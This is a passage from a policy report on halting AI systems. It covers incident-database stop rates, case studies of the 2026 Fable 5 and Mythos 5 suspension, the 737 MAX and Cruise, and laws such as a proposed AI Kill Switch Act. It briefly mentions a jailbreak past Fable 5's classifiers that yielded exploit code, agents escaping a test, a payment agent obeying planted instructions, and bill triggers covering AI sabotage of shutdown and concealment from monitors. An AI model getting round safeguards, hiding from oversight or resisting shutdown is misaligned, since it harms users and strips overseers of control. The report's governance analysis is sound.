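Human coders would not have settled every classification either. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts and eight models classified ten incidents from the same database. The experts agreed only moderately on how European law would rank each system's risk. Four of the models matched the experts' final answers here less often than expected by chance, although the best model caught up once the researchers clarified its instructions. The test was tiny, but it suggests that legal classifications need particular care. Perez's split between legal and technical gaps is one of these, and Perez has no figure for how often the two models agreed on it.

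These doubts do not change the finding that most incidents went unstopped. Of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically throughout, 83 per cent had no stop. Resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the overall figure from 80 to about 86 per cent.

### The deepfake rule

The claim that law is usually the missing element is much less secure. Perez instructed the models to treat harm from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap because, Perez reasoned, victims mainly lack a legal right to get the content removed and a remedy that works across borders. But Perez also accepted that platforms can't reliably screen out such content in advance, which someone else might call a technical gap.

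Perez tested the rule by reversing the 78 cases in which it had settled a disagreement between the models. That lowered the legal share from 80 per cent to 77 or 68 per cent, depending on how those cases were then counted. The test understates the rule's effect because the models had also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal-gap cases. If those 249 are left out, the legal share is 257 of 383, or 67 per cent. If they count as technical gaps, it falls to 257 of 632, or 41 per cent, which reverses the conclusion.

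Legal authority may also achieve little when nobody knows whom to order. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents from the same database and found that in 9.4 per cent neither the developer nor the operator was known. Four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes. Even if a court ordered a platform to remove a video, it could not order the anonymous forger to stop making more.

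Other results from Richards and colleagues support Perez's emphasis on institutions. When a large technology company had both built and run the system, many incidents drew little or no formal response, even though everyone knew who was responsible.

Perez's main example of a legal gap is also debatable, because it looks more like a case where a court could have stopped the use of a system but declined to. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, despite documented inaccuracy and racial bias. When its use was challenged, Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to keep using it at sentencing, with cautions.

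### What a database of failures leaves out

Suppose the finance manager pauses the payment agent in time, the bank returns the money and the technician fixes the weakness. No journalist hears about it, so the case never reaches the database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass: detectable harm occurs, someone recognises AI as the cause, a record survives, someone reports the incident, the database picks up the report, and the report is judged relevant. A successful pause usually prevents detectable harm, so the incident does not pass the first filter.

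The effect on the stop rate can be very large. Suppose companies stop 900 of 1,000 dangerous episodes in time, and the database captures 36 of the 100 failures but only 9 of the 900 successes. It will then show a stop rate of 20 per cent (9 of 45 incidents), although the true rate is 90 per cent. Perez acknowledges the problem and notes that the database accepts near misses, but nobody knows how many it contains.

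Incident databases also miss many failures. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared the AI Incident Database with a similar repository and found 16 incidents with "agent" in their titles in one and 20 in the other. Only six appeared in both.

The stop rate depends heavily on how researchers collect cases. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics had campaigned against and found that their owners had abandoned 24, or 60 per cent. Owners dropped some within hours of the discovery of harm, but Arkansas took three years to drop one that had cut disabled people's home-care hours. The researchers chose well-documented campaigns, so the 60 per cent figure, like the 20 per cent figure, is not a general rate.

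### Counting wrongful suspensions

Perez's study is more useful for finding missed suspensions than wrongful ones, because nearly every incident in the database begins with harm. But not all of the 972 incidents without a stop were missed suspensions. Some of the harm was minor, like the scrape and bruising the child suffered at the mall, and some was over before anyone could have known about it. The 340 unused stops are better candidates, but someone would still have to check what evidence people had at the time.

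Wrongful suspensions almost never appear in such data. A company that pauses a harmless agent for a day loses some business, but it has no incident to report because no AI system has injured anyone. Agent registries have the same weakness. In 390 of the 487 records that Kumar and colleagues collected, the sources did not show whether any safeguard had worked, and the researchers note that people seldom report safeguards that work.

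To count wrongful suspensions, companies would have to log every pause. Each entry would need the evidence available at the time, the milder measures considered, the length and effects of the pause, and what the inquiry found. Suppose a firm logs 200 pauses, and the inquiries find real danger in 30, no danger in 150 and no clear answer in 20. At least 75 per cent of the pauses were wrongful, and more if a milder measure would have dealt with some of the 30. The policy could still be a good one, because the danger was real in at least 15 per cent of cases, well above the roughly 2 per cent chance that justified the finance manager's overnight pause.

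The log should also include alarms after which nobody paused the agent, since those show what happens without a halt. Voluntary reports would not be enough, because a firm has little reason to publicise 150 needless interruptions to its customers' work. Mandatory reporting is beginning to appear. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a draft European code under which companies would explain the chain of events behind a serious incident, but a needless pause would rarely qualify as one. A regulator that wanted the figures would have to ask for the logs, and firms might report more honestly if it published only the totals.

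## Three suspensions followed from order to restart

Most suspensions leave no public record, but a few disrupt so many people that officials, companies and reporters document them in detail. Three of these are the US government's 2026 order against two of Anthropic's AI models, the 2019 grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, and California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's driverless cars. These cases can show how one step led to the next and who was harmed in ways nobody had planned for, but not how often suspensions are right, since only large or contested cases become this well known.

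### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. They shared an underlying model but had different safeguards. Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests.

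Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those classifiers. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies had called by Friday morning.

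Accounts differ on how much notice Anthropic had. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, but did not explain the threat. An official said the two sides had already talked for hours that day. According to Digital Today, Politico reported that the administration had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours. The formal order arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

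The US had no statute on stopping AI, so the Commerce Department used export-control law. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its models without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, points out that Lutnick did not explain which military uses the models made possible or how that danger justified barring foreigners from every country.

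Anthropic objected the same evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the bypass as narrow and said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a bypass. The company said nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm, and that recalling models on such evidence would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set by law.

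The government's case rested partly on how Anthropic had responded. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that officials had asked the company to fix the bypass or withdraw the model and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the government had issued the order reluctantly and that he wanted it lifted once the bypass was fixed. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Sacks's account implies that the government tried a milder measure first, while the source's denial leaves open the possibility that it had one available and did not use it.

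Anthropic's later tests support its view of the bypass. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. A pause prevents only the harm that an attacker could not do by other means, and Claude Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities, stayed online throughout. Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's response to it was disproportionate.

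But the government may have had other evidence. Semafor, cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. As Perez notes, the government disclosed no specific national-security finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the suspension was wrongful.

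The order was also much broader in practice than on paper, because Anthropic couldn't single out foreign users. Even organisations authorised to use Mythos 5 for defence with fewer safeguards lost access, although they didn't need a bypass. Nearly 150 security leaders asked the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Barring Anthropic's foreign employees could also have slowed the repair. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that such a control might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

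### How the models came back

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

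The technical fix was a new classifier that, according to Anthropic, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags harmless coding requests more often, and these then go to Opus 4.8. If the bypass exposed nothing dangerous, users gave up some convenience for very little extra safety. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong, which makes the worldwide halt harder to justify.

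There were conditions besides the classifier. In a letter reported by DW, Lutnick said he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively and address them. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another company facing such an order would therefore not know what it had to prove. There is a separate dispute over whether the government also used the order as leverage over Anthropic.

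Nobody independent reviewed the order while it was in force. S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler told Congress other departments had not formally reviewed it and that the law did not require them to. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order. The legal question was whether someone who prompts a model and reads its answer has received an export, even though the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes that reading as a considerable stretch, while Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible on its face. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to its lawyers at Spencer Fane (2026), so the court never ruled.

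### What users lost

The best evidence on users comes from *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026). The study followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. It measured how many of their pull requests, or proposed code changes, were merged into a project within seven days.

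The developers switched quickly. Before the suspension, 82.3 per cent of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5, and during it 74.6 per cent named Opus 4.8. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within a week by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), so the true effect may have been zero. The developers also didn't slow down, opening 4.8 pull requests per day before the release and 5.0 per day during the suspension.

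This is a weak measure of what they lost. In a sample Hua checked, the developers had merged 95 per cent of the changes themselves, so acceptance shows they considered the work finished, but not how good it was or how long it took. They also had only three days to come to depend on Fable 5. Other users may have suffered more. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes businesses whose work stopped halfway through a task. Thubron reports in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* that Legion said each day without Fable 5 eroded its ability to survive. Hua's data can't show what security teams lost without Mythos 5.

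Many of the developers did not go back to Fable 5. In the two weeks after access returned, only 26.9 per cent of their pull requests named it. The stricter classifier or Anthropic's usage limits may have put some of them off. Others may have found Opus 4.8 good enough.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them further forward, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it too high. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down even in level flight. Pilots could bring it back up with a switch, but five seconds later MCAS could push it down again.

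This happened on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The pilots countered MCAS more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) took a milder step than grounding the aircraft. It ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem, and Boeing began to rewrite the software. In an internal analysis that December, the FAA estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, or one every few years on average. The FAA expected a fix within months.

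On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Its pilots had followed the instructions and cut the power to the motor that MCAS used. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail surface by hand, and when they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again. In taking its milder measure, the FAA had assumed that pilots could carry it out in an emergency.

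China grounded the aircraft the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. That day the FAA still saw no basis for a grounding. It changed its mind on 13 March, after satellite tracking and wreckage from the site suggested that the two flights had behaved alike. Investigators had not established the cause of the second crash, and the FAA's order cited only the possibility that the two crashes shared a cause. That possibility justified the grounding, because a third crash could have killed hundreds of people and airlines could recover most of the cost of waiting. In hindsight, it looks as though the aircraft should have been grounded after the first crash.

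The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. Boeing repeatedly predicted one, and in December 2019 the FAA's head told the company that its schedule was unrealistic. The extra time proved useful because Boeing had to redesign the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers checked each other. In simulator tests in June 2019, FAA pilots had found another way a computer fault could push the nose down.

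When the FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after twenty months, it published what airlines had to do before each aircraft could carry passengers:

- Install software that compares both sensors, lets MCAS act only once each time they show the nose too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it.
- Separate some of the wiring to the tail.
- Test the sensors and fly the aircraft without passengers.
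- Train the pilots under a new programme that included time in a simulator.

The FAA had approved the original design, so it had its own reputation to protect. But it had published the proposed changes for public comment, and regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil examined them too. Europe cleared the aircraft two months later. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the aircraft until January 2023.

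Some of the damage from the grounding was permanent, even though the aircraft could return to service. Boeing kept building them until it ran short of places to park them, then stopped production for about four months in 2020. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the fuselages, laid off 2,800 workers that January. Boeing set aside more than $8 billion to compensate its airline customers, but a grounding order does not entitle a supplier's employees to compensation.

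The conditions also covered only the danger that had led to the grounding. They required proof that Boeing had fixed MCAS, but not that it built its aircraft properly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection.

### Cruise's driverless cars

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. In August 2023, after one collided with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet while the DMV investigated, and Cruise agreed.

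On the night of 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the company showed them video only up to the first stop, and that they learned of the dragging later from another agency. They received the full video on 13 October. Cruise insisted it had shown them everything. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that Cruise's staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that connection problems had probably kept some regulators from seeing it clearly. The staff knew about the dragging but didn't mention it. The firm blamed poor leadership and hostility towards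 regulators, and did not find that anyone had set out to deceive them. In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report about the crash with a federal safety agency and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

On 24 October 2023 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to test and operate cars without a driver, mainly because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented their safety, according to the DMV. Misrepresentation alone is a sensible reason to suspend, because a regulator that relies on a company's own video and data can't tell how dangerous the cars are once it stops trusting the company.

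The suspension was fairly narrow. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver, and its competitor Waymo kept running driverless taxis in the same city. The DMV set no end date, but it listed the steps Cruise had to complete, to the department's satisfaction, to get its permits back. Cruise did not fight the order in court. Two days after the order, it stopped its driverless cars across the country, although no other state had required it to.

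Cruise never got the permits back. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about 900 people, a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it put some cars back on the road in other states with people behind the wheel. On 10 December 2024, less than fourteen months after the suspension, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

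Cruise was losing large sums before the accident, and the suspension did not force GM to close it. But the suspension took away most of Cruise's small income and gave Waymo more than a year to move ahead. The DMV could have restored the permits with a letter, but Cruise would still have lost staff, its investor's confidence and time.

### The cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Boeing 737 MAX | Cruise |
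|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards | Similarities between two fatal crashes | A pedestrian's injuries and a dispute over disclosure |
| Proportionality | Aimed at foreign nationals but cut off everyone | Covered the whole fleet after a milder measure failed | Covered driverless cars but allowed tests with a safety driver |
| Reversibility | Models returned after 19 days, but many developers in Hua's study used Fable 5 less | Aircraft returned after 20 months, but some workers lost their jobs | Permits were restorable, but the business closed |
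| Review | No independent ruling on the order | Public comment and checks by foreign regulators | An inquiry commissioned by the company, but no court ruling |
| Resumption | A new classifier and assurances, only partly explained | Published fixes, tests and training | Steps set by the DMV, never completed |

Boeing was suspended for longer than Cruise and still recovered. Airlines couldn't easily replace its aircraft, because its only large competitor, Airbus, had years of orders to fill, and investors lent Boeing $25 billion in the spring of 2020. Cruise had little revenue and depended on one owner. A twelve-month suspension that one company survives can therefore permanently end another's operations. An authority that wants its suspension to be reversible has to estimate how long the halted party can survive without income, and hold the first review well before that time runs out.

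A good substitute reduces the harm a suspension does to users, but it also gives them less reason to return to the suspended service. Opus 4.8 let developers keep working without Fable 5, just as Waymo let people in San Francisco keep taking driverless taxis. In Posner's inequality, such a substitute lowers one part of H2, the harm to the public from a mistaken halt, but may raise another, the lasting loss to the halted company.

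The authorities also differed in how well they could check the facts. The FAA changed its mind because of satellite data and wreckage that Boeing did not control. The DMV depended on Cruise's video and waited ten days for the full recording. In Anthropic's case, the first warning came from a company that had invested in it, and the evaluation the government says it relied on remains undisclosed. A regulator with its own access to a system's logs and tests could have acted sooner against Cruise and might have found a narrower response to Fable 5.

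## What laws and bills on stopping AI provide

The United States, like many countries, has no national statute on stopping AI systems. Its officials used export-control law against Anthropic. Perez surveyed forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contained a binding stop requirement: the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's AI law, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules and California's AI Transparency Act.

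Of the seven, only the EU's Act, Vietnam's law and the older of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The Californian law, by contrast, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered an AI system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, but the system keeps running for everyone else. However, Perez left out laws on particular activities, such as vehicle codes, so the survey omits powers like the one California used to suspend Cruise's permits.

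The table compares the main provisions in force abroad with the leading American proposal, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026).

| Provision | Who may halt | Trigger | Measures | Review | Time limit and restart conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The organisation using the system | Its own reason to suspect a risk | Stop button, suspension of use | None specified | None specified |
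| EU AI Act, Articles 79–83 | National authorities | A risk or breach that they find | Correction, restriction, withdrawal, recall | The European Commission can review some national measures | No time limit; the company must remove the risk or breach |
| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | Its judgement that a measure is needed | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | None specified | None specified |
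| Korea, Article 60 | The head of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | Emergency shutdown | None specified, but the company may refuse for good cause | None specified |
| Vietnam, Article 12 | Developers, providers and state agencies | A serious incident | Suspension, recall, reassessment | None specified | None specified |
| China, 2023 and 2026 measures | Providers and regulators | Illegal content, a major security threat, or a serious or uncorrected violation | Stopping content, limiting or suspending a service | None specified | None specified |
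| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | The US Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" | From suspending one account to full shutdown | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | None specified |

None of these provisions makes an order lapse automatically. Where the table shows no review, a company may still be able to challenge an order under the country's general administrative law, but the provision itself does not guarantee a prompt decision.

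### Why no official can press the EU's stop button

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a "high-risk" system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. High-risk systems include AI for recruitment and credit scoring. The provider, which develops the system, must build this in, and the deployer, which uses the system, appoints the people who can press the button. An agent that only pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that sorted the manufacturer's job applicants would.

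The EU AI Act gives public authorities no power over the stop button because it largely follows European product-safety law, which regulates what companies may sell and leaves the operation of a product to its owner. Under Article 79, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the rules can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it, and can step in if the company doesn't. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the rules but are still dangerous, and Article 83 covers formal failings such as missing documents.

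Under the Act, a recall can include disabling the use of a system, so an authority can eventually have a running system stopped. Three weeks may be soon enough for a biased recruitment tool, but not for an agent that is hacking into hospitals.

The deployer has to act sooner. Article 26(5) requires it to suspend its use of a system without undue delay, and to inform the authority and the provider or distributor, if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions may create a risk. Perez objects that deployers can't discover such risks independently, because they can't inspect the model and depend on what the provider tells them. The suspension applies only to that deployer. If a hospital stops using a diagnostic system because it finds a dangerous fault, other hospitals can keep using the system until they or the authority act. The Act requires the parties to notify one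 another, but nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

The duties can also fall on a company that is poorly placed to carry them out. A business that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes the provider, even if the original developer still runs the underlying model. The original developer must then give the new provider reasonable technical access, but mainly to help the new provider show that the system meets the Act's requirements.

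Article 93(1)(c) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a kind of model that other firms build many different products on. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the EU's broadest power to stop AI, since withdrawing one model could disable every product that depends on it.

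Most of these provisions were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Korea, Vietnam and China

Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has provided for emergency shutdowns since 2020. Under Article 60, the head of any central government agency can ask a company to carry one out to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. The agency can make this request even if the company sees no danger. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, so an agency might request a shutdown that a company cannot perform.

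Perez doubts that the Korean power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and no dedicated body coordinates it. This is a reasonable inference from the text, which can't show whether companies have built the function voluntarily or whether officials have practised using it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, does not solve this problem. It lets the science minister order a company to end a violation after an investigation, and mentions emergency shutdown only as a subject for research funding.

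Under Vietnam's AI law, in force since 1 March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system when a serious incident occurs, and notify the authorities. Users must record and report the incident. State agencies can require a suspension, recall or reassessment when necessary, without waiting for the developer or provider to fail in these duties.

The Vietnamese authority can also order a system suspended before any incident if the system poses a risk of serious harm and was already running when the law took effect. This power lasts only for a transitional period of twelve months, or eighteen in healthcare, education and finance, and will expire in 2027. After that, the authority can order a suspension only under Article 12, which requires an incident first.

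China's rules are mainly about controlling information. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend a service if the provider refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious. Rules on human-like chatbots, in force since July 2026, require a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the relevant records. Fines under those rules reach 200,000 yuan (less than $30,000), so losing the service would be a greater threat to a large company than the fine.

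*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes government-backed guidelines that divide the handling of an AI incident into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. The guidelines also call for companies to assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped, since most of its current measures concern content and security.

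### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It applies to a company that sells others access to such a system and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. As written, they exclude models that a company uses only internally. They probably also exclude models published for others to download and run, because the bill refers to access through hosted services and similar means.

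A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and whether to require milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving its users to an earlier version. Other writers recommend a similar set of graduated measures, but the Secretary could decide not to require the milder ones.

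After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary could issue an emergency order if one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside testing:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
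- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The threshold of ten deaths is too high for a measure meant to prevent irreversible harm, but the loss-of-control trigger is so broad that it could cover minor faults. A payment agent that follows a fraudster's planted instructions is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, so three bad payments might justify an emergency order if the agent used a covered model. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which here would mean suspending one account. But the bill does not require the Secretary to find that serious harm is likely, which a court must do under *Winter*.

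It is also unclear whether the bill would have covered either of the events its sponsors cite. Broadband Breakfast points out that the intrusion at Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. OpenAI's critics could reply that the test was no longer controlled once the agents escaped. Researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody had shown that the model was pursuing a goal of its own or had caused deaths or large losses.

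A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would then check, for example by inspecting the site. According to Perez, no other American proposal on stopping AI requires a company to preserve the weights. A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million a day for other violations. A company that earned the qualifying minimum of $500 million from its system could owe that entire amount after 25 days.

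The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. The Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days in *FDIC v. Mallen* partly because a grand jury had already examined the evidence, whereas under the bill nobody outside the executive branch would have examined it.

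The biggest omission is that nobody would have to decide whether the company could resume, even after it had obeyed the order, fixed the fault and proved that the fix worked. Congress could solve this by making each order lapse after, say, fourteen days unless the Secretary justified it again, and by requiring the Secretary to state when issuing the order what the company must show.

Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is still in committee and that Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, though by then he will hold the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House.

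### Other proposals in America and Britain

A Senate bill would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency cutoff. In September, Mark (2026) reported in *Senate BLOCKS AI ‘kill switch’ bill* that senators had stopped John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, from speeding up the bill's consideration. That vote concerned the timetable, so it does not show how many senators oppose the cutoff requirement itself. A separate Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

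Overriding state law would matter most in California, which has considered powers to stop AI for longer than Congress has. In 2024 the legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a large model, its training and every copy under their control, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026 Newsom ordered an expert panel to develop new safety measures, as Chen reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026).

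California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law gives the officials who receive these reports any power to stop the model.

Another Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, did not become law, but it set a clear trigger for suspension and a clear condition for resuming, which the AI Kill Switch Act lacks. If a user of a companion chatbot expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the exchange and decided what to do. The moderator would have worked for the chatbot company, so the review would not have been independent, and a person in distress might have been left waiting.

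Members of Britain's House of Lords called for a last-resort power to shut down dangerous AI systems, describing it as a "vital safety net" (Fadilpašić, *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, 2026). The Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). The government's main reason, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), was that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available or was developed elsewhere.

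Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has some sympathy with this view. According to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, he thinks one country's off switch would be largely ineffective unless AI providers and the companies that run the infrastructure cooperated.

In October the British government sought other powers through an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would help it investigate AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticises the clause for giving ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. Such inspections could provide the evidence for halting an AI system, but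 the details depend on later regulations.

### Arguments over a statutory power

Supporters say a statute would give officials a known procedure, so they would not have to improvise. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials would at least have to consult other departments, report to Congress and defend the order in court if the company challenged it. But the bill does not restrict the use of export controls, so officials could still use them and avoid these duties. To prevent that, Congress would have to make the new procedure the only one for emergency halts, or attach the same safeguards to export controls used for that purpose.

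A statute could also require companies to build the means to stop a system in advance. An order to stop is useless if the company can't carry it out, and companies have little commercial reason to spend money on interrupting their own products. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that supports the bill, argues that reliable controls would win customers' trust and help companies sell AI for higher-stakes work. That is plausible, but if it were reliably true, companies would need less compulsion. Lieu's office also cites a poll in which 86 per cent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, though those voters may not want a cabinet secretary to control it.

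The British government's objection is much stronger for a foreign or widely copied model than for a system inside the country. If a British hospital's AI started giving patients the wrong doses, an order to switch it off would protect those patients even if the same model kept running in California. A national power could therefore be useful in local emergencies but still fail against an attack from abroad. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related argument that British firms also need to depend less on foreign technology.

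Critics also worry that a power over the developer does not cover every place where an agent can be halted. Perez found no instrument in force that addresses the servers running an agent, the processors or the power supply. A statute that covered all of them would work better against an escaped agent, but it would also give officials control over much more activity that is harmless.

Regulation may also delay access to useful models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. Those figures concern regulation in general, so they don't measure the effect of a power limited to emergencies.

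Reading a law is not enough to tell whether a power to halt AI would work or whether officials would use it well. For example, the wording doesn't show how long three departments would take to agree, or whether a minister would halt a popular product on uncertain evidence. A regulator could test part of this by ordering a company, without warning, to stop a test copy of its system, then measuring how long the halt took and what kept running.

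### Rules inside AI companies

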